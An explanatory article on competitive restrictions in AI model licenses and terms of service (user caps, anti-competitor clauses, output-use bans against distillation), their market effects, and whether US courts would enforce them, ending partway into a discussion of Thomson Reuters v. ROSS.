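# How competitive restrictions in AI model licenses affect market concentration and safety incentives

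## What are competitive restrictions in AI model licenses?

Competitive restrictions are terms in an AI model's license, or in the terms of service of an AI product, that limit what rivals may do with the model or stop customers from building rival products with it. Many large AI developers use them.

An early and much-discussed case is Llama 2, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) that Meta released on July 18, 2023. Meta (2023) called the model open source, offered it free for research and commercial use, and argued that open access made it safer because many outside developers could test it for faults. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* was less open than the label "open source" suggests. It required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users around the release date to request a separate license, which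 Meta could refuse. It also prohibited everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, except models derived from Llama 2.

Very few companies are that big. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, named three social media competitors of Meta that the number seemed to fit: Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at Gartner, told Robison that the clause looked like a way to keep large competitors from profiting from Meta's work. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester thought Meta wanted to become the default supplier, and that giving away a capable model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. Both readings could be true, which is part of why such clauses are hard to judge. The release put pressure on the companies ahead of Meta in AI and shut out a few of its peers, but it also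 gave almost everyone else a capable model for free.

### Weights and APIs

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes them as the formula for turning an input into an output. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them so that the model predicts its training data better. To run the trained model, a user needs the weights, enough computing power, and a program to do the arithmetic. That program is usually simple to rewrite, so anyone who has the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

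Some developers publish a model's weights under a license. Such a model is called open-weight because others can download and run it themselves, even if the license restricts how they use it. Other developers keep the weights and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request to the model, which runs on the developer's or a hosting company's computers, and receives only the answer. In this case, the terms of service serve as the license. A developer can offer the same model both ways, as Meta did with Llama 2, which was available for download and through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

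"Open-weight" does not mean "open source", although Meta uses the latter term for its models. As Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licenses that discriminate against fields of endeavor. A license that permits most work but forbids improving other language models discriminates in this way. The Federal Trade Commission, one of two US antitrust agencies, also settled on "open-weights". Its then chair, Lina Khan, explained in 2024 that the software definition of open source does not apply neatly to AI.

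A developer can enforce the same restriction more easily in an API's terms of service than in a license for downloaded weights. Every API request passes through computers that the developer or its host runs, so the developer can review how an account behaves and close it, although Henderson and Lemley note that such monitoring may mean reading confidential material. The developer cannot cut off access to weights that have been downloaded. Meta may terminate the Llama 2 license of a company that breaches it, and the company must then delete its copy, but the copy is on the company's own machines, where Meta cannot look. Chae and colleagues observe that open-weight developers often lack any practical means to monitor downstream use or correct it. A restriction in a license for weights therefore depends on the law and on the licensee's willingness to comply.

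Most popular open-weight models carry no competitive restriction of their own. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in January 2026, and found that 61.4% used permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which grant broad rights to use, change and pass on the model. A permissive license can be misleading, though, because some smaller models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek carry an MIT license but remain subject to the terms of the older models on which DeepSeek built them.

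### Three kinds of clause

A user-count cap withdraws the standard license, or adds duties to it, above a set number of users. The best-known cap is Meta's 700 million users, which the company kept for Llama 3.2 and again in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

An anti-competitor clause prohibits customers from using a model or service to build a competing model, product or service. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have both had such a clause in their terms.

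An output-use ban forbids customers from using a model's outputs to train or improve other models. Llama 2's license included such a ban. Meta lifted it a year later with Llama 3.1 and instead asked developers of derivative models to begin the models' names with "Llama".

Some licenses set a threshold based on a company's revenue instead of its number of users. This works much like a user-count cap but can restrict different firms, since a service may have many users and little revenue, or the reverse.

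In practice, developers combine these clauses. Henderson and Lemley collected eight developers' terms from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's combined two of the types by barring customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant were broader and covered any other AI service, whether or not it competed with Microsoft. A hospital might therefore breach them by using Copilot's answers to train a small model that sorts the hospital's mail.

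*Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews the terms of 13 AI services as of early 2023, nearly all of which assigned ownership of the output to the user. A customer can therefore own a text, at least on paper, and still have promised not to train a model on it.

Competitive restrictions are easy to confuse with terms against harmful use because developers often put both in the same document. The Llama 2 license, for example, incorporates an acceptable use policy that prohibits weapons development, malware, fraud and harassment, among other things. Those prohibitions apply to small startups and large rivals alike and depend on the harm an act may do to others, whereas a competitive restriction depends on the user's position in the market or on whether the user is building another model or product. Licenses that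 contain both kinds of terms are hard to classify as a whole. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) puts the Llama licenses in a class of "AI-restricted" licenses, separate from the Responsible AI Licenses that aim to prevent harmful applications, although the Llama licenses also restrict harmful uses. Classifying each clause by what it restricts works better, since a developer may defend an output-use ban on safety grounds.

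### Distillation

Output-use bans exist mainly because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer with a weaker model sends a large number of prompts to the stronger one, then trains its own model on the prompts and answers until it gives similar answers to similar prompts. The developer can do this through an API, without access to the stronger model's weights.

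Researchers at Stanford gave an early demonstration in 2023 with a model called Alpaca. They started from the published weights of a Llama model and trained it on answers they had collected from OpenAI. By Henderson and Lemley's account, the result was a compact model whose output resembled ChatGPT's. (How near such copies come to the original in general is a matter for experiment.)

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic objects to distillation by competitors, because it believes they can acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, that independent development would take. A competitor pays mostly for the original model's answers and a training run,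 and avoids the original developer's spending on research, failed experiments and computing power. If enough competitors do this, the original developer has less time to earn back what it spent.

Anthropic gives safety as a second reason. A developer may have trained its model to refuse help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a distilled copy is unlikely to keep those refusals. This worry is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and either motive could lead it to write the same clause.

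Developers have few other defenses. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights or outputs, so terms of use are the main hope for private enforcement. They also note the irony that companies which trained their models on content scraped from others now want to stop others from doing the same to them.

### Concentration, market power and foreclosure

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, with shares in percent:

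HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent produce an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm closes and the largest picks up all its customers, the shares become 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the index rises to 3,800. A monopoly has the maximum index of 10,000. The Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the US guidelines for reviewing mergers, treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms is above that threshold, at 2,000, and a market of six is below it, at 1,667.

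It can be unclear what to count when measuring market share for AI models. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales of them, so its share depends on whether one measures revenue, users, downloads or the volume of text its models process.

Concentration matters because it often goes with market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing enough customers to make the move unprofitable. The International Competition Network (2019), an association of competition authorities, explains that references to raising prices are shorthand for the various ways a firm can use this power. For example, an AI developer with market power might keep its prices the same but offer slower service or stricter limits on use. But a firm with a large share has little market power if its customers can quickly switch to another supplier.

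Foreclosure means denying rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete effectively. It can be an outright refusal, but the Justice Department's *Guideline 5*, also written for mergers, lists subtler forms, such as withholding some features, lowering quality, worsening the terms of access or delaying improvements. Even the threat of foreclosure can do damage, because a firm may hesitate to invest in a business that depends on continued supply from a competitor. How much a rival suffers depends heavily on whether it has substitutes. A social media company that could not get Llama 2 lost little if it had a comparable model of its own or could download one from someone else.

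A developer does not always gain by restricting its rivals' access. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a developer that sells API access to other firms and competes with them for the same end users, as Anthropic does when it sells both Claude and its own coding tool, Claude Code. Giving those firms worse service moves some of their users to the developer's own product, but it also drives some of the firms away, and the developer loses their API payments. In the model, the developer discriminates only when the gain from attracting users outweighs the loss of API payments. That is more likely when its own product earns a high margin, and less likely when API access is expensive or rivals can easily leave. The paper is theoretical and concerns the quality and level of access more than contract terms, but a developer faces much the same choice when it decides whether to write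 an anti-competitor clause.

### From clauses to concentration, and from concentration to safety

A license clause that keeps rivals from learning cheaply from a leading model may help the leader stay ahead for longer and leave the market with fewer strong firms. But a rival may ignore the clause or use another model. The developer also might never have published its weights without the clause, in which case the restriction came with wider access than the alternative. US officials have praised open models on competition grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) quotes Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that open models remove a significant barrier to entry for startups. However, Slater was talking about "truly open" models, and a license with a cap or an output-use ban falls between open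 and closed.

It is also unclear how market concentration affects safety investment, meaning the money, staff and computing power a developer commits, and the delays it accepts, to reduce harm from its models. A frontier developer, whose models are at or near the highest current capability, might test for longer if no competitor were close behind. It might just as plausibly become careless if its customers had no alternative. A government could find a small number of developers easier to supervise, or they could be influential enough to resist supervision.

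Competition law also makes it harder for developers to agree among themselves to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a proposal for frontier developers to pause work on any model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the paper, a developer that pauses on its own raises little antitrust concern, but a pause that competitors coordinate may raise more.

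## What do the clauses forbid, and whom do they catch?

The large developers' API terms look similar, but some forbid customers only from building a competing model, while others forbid any competing product or service, a difference that decides many practical cases.

OpenAI's rule is narrower. The May 2025 version of its agreement for business customers forbids them to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". (OpenAI has since issued a version dated January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), part of a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.) Google's terms for its Gemini API similarly forbid customers to use the services to develop models that compete with those services.

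Neither clause stops a customer from selling a rival product. A company can build a chatbot on an OpenAI model and sell it against ChatGPT, as long as it does not use the output to develop a competing model. But "develop" is broader than "train", so the clause, read literally, covers ordinary programming help as well as distillation. A rival developer that has an OpenAI model write part of its training software is using output to develop a competing model, even if none of that output ends up in the training data.

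Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader. Customers may not use the services to build "a competing product or service", including by training a competing model, or support anyone else's attempt to do so. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms was about as broad. Anthropic sells a general assistant that can do most kinds of office work, so a literal reading would rule out a great many products. However, the same commercial terms allow customers to power their own products with Claude, which would mean little if every overlap counted as competition. The clause contains no test for which overlaps count.

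### A startup with a coding tool

Suppose a startup sells a coding assistant. When a programmer asks for a function, the assistant sends the request to a large model through an AI developer's API, receives five candidate answers and shows the programmer the best one. Having the large model judge the candidates every time would be slow and expensive, so the startup has it compare 100,000 pairs of candidates once and trains its own small model on the results. The small model only ranks the large model's answers and cannot write code itself.

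The assistant itself doesn't breach OpenAI's terms, even though it competes with OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, because the clause concerns models. The startup used OpenAI's output to build the ranking model, so the clause forbids that model if it competes with OpenAI's products. It hardly does on its own, although OpenAI could point out that it improves an assistant that does compete.

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older text, dealt with this case more directly. It let customers use output to develop models intended mainly to categorize, classify or organize data, provided they did not distribute those models or make them commercially available to third parties. A ranking model fits that description. If the startup keeps the model on its own servers and its customers see only the winning answer, it can argue that it has not made the model available to anyone. If it ships the model inside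 a desktop program, it has distributed the model and lost the exception.

Under Anthropic's terms, the assistant is already in doubt because Anthropic sells Claude Code. The ranking model is less clearly restricted. Anthropic's customer help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, allows customers to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's own, such as classifiers and semantic search tools. But its list of prohibited uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce, which is how the startup uses the large model's verdicts. Banning all training targets would also rule out classifiers trained on labels from Claude and cancel much of the permission, so Anthropic more likely means targets for competing models only. Still, the page also states that customers need written permission to train or develop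 AI models with Anthropic's services, and a careful startup would ask for it.

A startup that guesses wrong could lose its supplier. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the restriction, and accepts no liability for the customer's lost profits. OpenAI may also suspend a customer for a violation. Its agreement rules out most claims for lost profits on either side, except when a customer breaks the restrictions. Even then, it generally limits total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted willfully. However a court interpreted the clause, losing the model would probably hurt a small company more than paying damages.

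### Licenses for downloadable models

The startup could avoid most of these questions by running an open-weight model on rented computers. The restrictions in such models' licenses depend less on what a company builds than on its size or whether it hosts the model for others.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) permits both the coding assistant and the ranking model. If the startup distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs, or makes it available, the model's name must begin with "Llama". A product that contains Llama must also display "Built with Llama". The license excludes only companies with more than 700 million monthly active users.

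Meta applies the cap once per version, counting users in the calendar month before release, which for Llama 2 meant June 2023, as Robison noted. A company that passes 700 million later keeps its license, which a Meta spokesperson confirmed for Llama 2. The wording also implies that a company with 710 million users in the month Meta counts stays excluded even if half of them later leave.

The count includes all products of the company and its affiliates, whether or not they use Llama, so a large social network could not run Llama even as an internal tool for its accountants. The network could, however, buy accounting software that includes Llama, because the cap does not apply to a company that receives Llama from a licensee as part of a finished product for end users.

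Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, targeted different companies when it released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. The license on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page sets a condition for "Model as a Service" businesses, which give third parties access to a language model, for example through an API, and meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over any consecutive 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

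All revenue counts toward the threshold, including revenue unrelated to K3. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and concludes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. The definition excludes companies that build K3 into particular features of their own products and companies that only relay requests to models hosted elsewhere. The startup with the coding assistant is in the first group, so it needs no agreement, however much it earns.

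K3's license also has a branding rule, which applies independently of the hosting rule. A commercial product or service that uses K3 must prominently display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. That revenue threshold is twelve times the hosting rule's $20 million a year. Neither rule applies to purely internal use, or to a company that gets K3 through Moonshot's official products or a certified hosting partner.

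The Chinese developer MiniMax also uses a $20 million threshold in the license for its M3 model, but counts only annual revenue from products that use the model. A company whose M3 products bring in more than that needs prior written authorization to use the model commercially, while other commercial users only have to send MiniMax a one-time notice. All commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3". A huge retailer could therefore put M3 into a minor service and just send the notice, while a much smaller company with one successful M3 product would have to ask permission.

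DeepSeek has no such thresholds. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page lists the model's own license as MIT, and ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026) records the same license for the earlier DeepSeek-R1. Users may distill the model and need only keep the copyright notice with any copies. A customer who uses a DeepSeek model through another company's service may still have to follow that company's terms. For instance, NVIDIA offers V4-Pro under its own trial terms and model agreement.

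| Terms | What they forbid | Whom they affect | When the test applies | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement | Using output to develop competing AI models, with exceptions | All customers | Throughout the contract | OpenAI may suspend access |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Building any competing product or service | All customers | Throughout the contract | Anthropic may suspend access |
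| Meta, Llama 3.2 cap | All use under the standard license | Companies with over 700 million monthly users, including affiliates' | Once, for the month before release | The company must ask Meta for a license |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 naming duty | Releasing a model trained on Llama or its outputs under an unrelated name | Anyone who releases such a model | On release | The name must begin with "Llama" |
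| Moonshot AI, K3 hosting rule | Commercial use without a separate agreement | Model hosts with over $20 million in revenue, including affiliates' | Over any consecutive 12 months | The host must reach an agreement with Moonshot |
| Moonshot AI, K3 branding duty | Unbranded use | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Whenever a product is above either figure | The product must display "Kimi K3" |
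| MiniMax, M3 | Commercial use without authorization | Companies whose products using M3 earn over $20 million | Yearly revenue | The company must get written authorization |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, MIT license | No competitive use | No one | Never | Users only keep the copyright notice |

### One company under two licenses

The timing of these tests can matter as much as the numbers. Plume, a hypothetical messaging company, has an enormous number of users but shows no advertisements and earns little.

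Meta released Llama 3.2 on September 25, 2024, so the cap applied to a company's monthly users in August. Plume had 650 million that month and could use the model under the standard license. By March 2025 it had 720 million, but it could still use Llama 3.2 and even build new products on it. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with the same cap, which now applied to March's users, so Plume needed Meta's permission to use the new model. Counting users only in the month before each release thus protects a growing company's existing products without giving it a right to the next model.

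In August 2026 Plume adopts Kimi K3 for an assistant in its messaging app and for an API that lets outside developers send K3 their own prompts. The API makes Plume a Model as a Service business. Its total revenue is $1.5 million a month, or $18 million over twelve months, so it doesn't need an agreement with Moonshot yet. But its assistant has far more than 100 million users, so it must display "Kimi K3" from the start.

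In January 2027 Plume's revenue rises to $2 million a month. Each new month adds half a million dollars to the twelve-month total:

- January to April 2027: the total climbs from $18.5 million to exactly $20 million, which does not exceed the threshold.
- May 2027: the total for June 2026 to May 2027 is 7 × $1.5 million + 5 × $2 million = $20.5 million.

From then on, Plume needs an agreement. A test based on calendar years would not have affected it until November, when its 2027 revenue reached $22 million. Plume would also need an agreement to keep K3 in its messaging app, because the license requires one before "any commercial purpose", not just for the API. The app alone would never have triggered the rule.

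Plume could escape the restriction by closing the API. It is less clear that a fall in revenue would help, because the license refers to "any" consecutive 12 months. On a strict reading, one year above the revenue threshold meets that condition permanently.

### How the licenses changed

Meta was the first to relax its terms, dropping its output-use ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Mitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* compares the new license with the previous one line by line. Meta kept the cap of 700 million users and the naming requirement, only shortening the required name from "Llama 3" to "Llama". A rival below the cap may now distill Llama into a competing model, but if it releases that model, it must include "Llama" in the name.

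According to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), Meta renamed its Llama API "Meta Model API" on July 9, 2026 and removed the 700 million limit from the API's terms. This is a third party's reading, and ConductAtlas (2026) logged further revisions on August 7 and September 13, so the July wording may not have lasted. The change applied only to the API, where Meta can still cut off a large rival, not to the license for the downloadable Llama 3.2.

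Moonshot moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025, it released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT license with one added sentence, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* (2025), an entry in a catalog of software licenses, still classes this license as permissive. This is somewhat justified because large companies had to credit the model but did not need permission to use it. K3's hosting rule, a year later, was the first to require them to get permission. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that Moonshot no longer calls the license a modified MIT license, and describes the model as open-weight, not open source.

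MiniMax has changed its license terms several times. An early license, for MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-VL-01, borrowed much of its wording from Meta. It set a snapshot cap at 100 million users, a seventh of Meta's figure, and banned using the models or their output to improve any other large language model. By February 2026 MiniMax had dropped both restrictions. The license in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5* (2026) has no user-count cap, revenue threshold or output-use ban.

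MiniMax prohibited all commercial use of its next model, M2.7, without prior written authorization. Its definition of commercial use covered any paid product that relied on the model, however small. One user asked on the model's Hugging Face page whether writing a commercial application with M2.7's help would count. Ryan Lee of MiniMax responded to complaints there by explaining that hosting companies had been offering degraded copies under MiniMax's name, and that this made the model look bad. Lee added that personal use was free and that companies should get in touch but would not necessarily have to pay.

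Several users objected, reasonably, that the license did not say this. A company that relied on Lee's more lenient account would have had little protection if MiniMax changed its mind. The later text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026) adds a clause that expressly permits personal use, including coding and developing applications on one's own computers, but it still does not settle whether someone may then sell an application made that way. MiniMax dropped the blanket rule with M3, and Lee presented the new license as a response to the complaints, according to PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*.

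These developers have not changed their licenses in a common direction. Meta allowed distillation and kept its cap, while Moonshot began to charge for something it had given away. MiniMax tried a cap, no restriction, a ban on commercial use and a revenue threshold, apparently looking for a way to earn money while still publishing its weights. One developer's models can therefore have quite different terms, so a company has to check the license of the version it uses.

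### Who can change the terms

A company that downloads weights can be more certain of the terms it has accepted than a customer of an online service can. The licenses for Llama 3.2 and Kimi K3 contain no clause that lets the developer amend them later, so new conditions generally come with a new model.

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 generative AI tools. Newman and Sawicki started from a venture capital firm's list of the most-visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. They collected the terms between January and May 2025 and had at least two research assistants review each set. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. The sample leaves out several products for large businesses that depend on private contracts, so it provides little evidence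 of what a big customer can negotiate.

Standard business terms can be somewhat gentler. Anthropic may change its commercial terms at any time, but a change normally takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it or notifies the customer, and does not apply retroactively. Changes that respond to new laws take effect immediately. The startup with the coding assistant could therefore be free to train a ranking model in March but prohibited from doing so by May. It could presumably keep the version it had already trained, but it might not be able to train the next one on new outputs. A company that dislikes Kimi K3's terms is better off because it can keep running K2 under K2's license for as long as K2 is good enough.

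## Would a court enforce the clauses?

To stop a rival in court, a developer needs a legal claim that covers what the rival did. Copyright would be the most useful because it binds even people who never agreed to the license. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers hold copyright in what they are trying to control, and argue that their contracts are much weaker without it. Their argument mainly concerns US law.

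### What is there to license?

A copyright license permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, such as copying a program. A licensee who breaks a condition of that permission is copying without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement. But if copyright does not cover something, nobody needs a copyright license to copy it.

Model outputs probably fall outside copyright. In 2023 the US Copyright Office announced that it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, for example, the machine chooses the rhymes and the words. Karim (2026) notes in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that the courts also required a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the Supreme Court declined to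 hear. If anyone owned an output, it would more likely be a user who wrote a creative prompt than the model's developer, and in distillation that user is the developer's rival.

Weights are a harder case. Humans choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a method for turning inputs into outputs. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley respond that object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They describe training fairly, but a court could still decide that the human choices were creative enough for copyright protection.

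A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights embody that selection. However, gathering whatever is available on the internet involves little creative selection. The argument would also be awkward for a developer facing lawsuits from authors who say that its models contain copies of their books, which developers generally deny. The software that runs a model is a better candidate for copyright, but a rival can write its own.

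Meta relied on copyright in 2023, when it sent takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting Llama. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

### Who has agreed to the contract?

A developer without a copyright claim can still sue for breach of contract. US courts readily accept online terms as contracts if the user had reasonable notice of them. Anthropic and Meta normally meet this standard, because Anthropic makes customers accept its terms when they open an account and Meta requires agreement before an official download of Llama.

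But a contract binds only the people who made it. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a California federal court rejected Meta's claim against a company that had scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in, because the terms did not cover visitors without an account. Similarly, people often upload copies of open-weight models with the license changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of these copies may never have agreed to the original terms.

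Outputs can reach outsiders in the same way. Suppose the startup with the coding assistant posts its 100,000 comparisons online, and a larger company trains a competing model on them. The larger company never agreed to the restriction, and obtaining the text does not bind it. The developer might sue the startup, especially if the startup knowingly helped the larger company, but developers generally let customers share outputs. Even if the developer won, a small startup could hardly pay for the harm, and a judgment against it would not stop the larger company.

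### Can a contract replace copyright?

Even a customer who clearly accepted the terms may have a defense called preemption. Contract law in the United States is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the contract claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim for copying, but they disagree about whether a promise is enough.

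*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) concerned a database of telephone listings sold on disc under a license that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the disc and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the license. It reasoned that copyright binds everyone but a contract binds only its parties, so a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright. On this view, copyright law almost never overrides a contract, and a developer could enforce an output-use ban against its own customer.

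*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) reached the opposite result. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and displaying them in search results, drawing visitors away from its site. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The Second Circuit, based in New York, held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim because Genius was really trying to control reproduction.

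Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same situation, since a developer would also be using a contract to control copying of text it does not own. The resemblance is strong, but Google displayed the transcriptions word for word, whereas a distilled model learns from answers and need not repeat them. A developer could argue that its clause restricts a use of the text rather than the copying of it.

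Most courts have held that federal copyright law can preempt state protection even for text that copyright does not cover, because Congress left such material unprotected so that the public could use it. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned differently in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), a case about an allegedly stolen idea, and Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will treat that decision as an outlier.

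Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco took another approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling the data. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, even if the claims were not equivalent to copyright claims. This is called conflict preemption, and he found three conflicts:

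- X held only a non-exclusive license to its users' posts, but wanted to exclude others from them as an owner could.
- Its terms would have eliminated fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.
- X also wanted to control material that Congress had left free for anyone to use, such as user names and likes.

An output-use ban has much the same problems. The developer usually assigns any rights in the output to the customer, then forbids the customer to train on it. The developer also denies competitors the fair use argument it relies on when it trains on other people's writing. But Alsup's ruling does not bind other courts, and the *ProCD* decision did not address conflict preemption.

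The outcome may therefore depend on where the case is heard. Henderson and Lemley say the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, reject the *ProCD* approach. The uncertainty about the Ninth matters most because that circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

The type of clause matters too. Courts are more willing to enforce a promise to pay than a ban on copying, so MiniMax's and Moonshot's revenue thresholds may be easier to enforce than an output-use ban if they lead to a paid license. Terms against harmful use also have better prospects. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy and has little to do with who may copy a text. A clause like Anthropic's, which bars any competing product, is further from copyright than an output-use ban, which might help it survive preemption. But it is closer to a plain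 agreement not to compete, which may raise antitrust problems.

### Copyright misuse

If a court found copyright in a model's weights, the developer could sue for infringement, but the competitive restriction in its license might defeat the claim.

The leading case is *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990). Lasercomb made software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard into boxes. Its standard license forbade customers to develop competing die-making software for 99 years. The defendants clearly infringed Lasercomb's copyright by copying its program and selling it as their own, but the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce the copyright because Lasercomb had used its control over copies of the program to keep customers from writing competing ones. The defendants could raise this misuse defense even though they had not signed the standard license, and Lasercomb could not enforce its copyright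 until it had ended the misuse.

The Fifth Circuit adopted the doctrine in *Alcatel v. DGI Technologies* (1999). Alcatel licensed its telephone-switching software only for use with its own equipment, which gave it indirect control over cards it had no copyright in.

Llama 2's ban on using it to improve other language models resembles Lasercomb's clause. If Meta had sued someone for infringing a copyright in the weights, the defendant could have argued that Meta was using that copyright to control models it did not write. But courts do not accept the defense easily. In Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, discussed below, the trial court "breezily" rejected it, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

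Misuse is a defense only to a claim based on copyright. If OpenAI sued a customer for breach of contract over uncopyrightable output, it would not be asserting a copyright, so the customer could not raise misuse and would have to rely on preemption, antitrust law or a more general public policy argument. Developers can therefore avoid *Lasercomb* by suing in contract, but only against their customers. Suing anyone else under copyright would expose the clause to a misuse defense.

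### Trade secrets and computer misuse

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights that never leave a developer's servers can qualify, so a rival who bribed an employee for them would face serious legal liability. Published weights are no longer secret, so trade secret law does not protect them.

The legal status of distillation through an API is less clear. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. Researchers have used queries to recover the exact values of some layers of a closed model, which fits the usual meaning well. A distiller only trains its own model to give similar answers. If that counts as reverse engineering, trade secret law permits it, although courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid it. If it doesn't count, the developer still has to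 show that the distiller took a secret, even though the distiller took only answers that the developer sells to the public.

The main US computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. For years many courts read it to cover anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who looked up a license plate for money. The Court held that the officer did not exceed his access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers does not exceed their access under the Act, though they may be breaking a contract.

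Older property claims do not help much either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that interfering with someone's computer is a trespass only if it harms the computer or the owner's interest in it. Ordinary API requests do not cause such harm. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office does not consider bypassing a model's safety guardrails to be breaking such a lock.

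### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against a company that had trained an AI system on a competitor's material without permission. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling may appear to help developers who want to stop distillation.

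Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival search tool that would answer plain-language questions with passages from court opinions, and hired LegalEase to produce training material. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages, which it labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. It based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. ROSS's tool learned from the memos which passages answered which questions.

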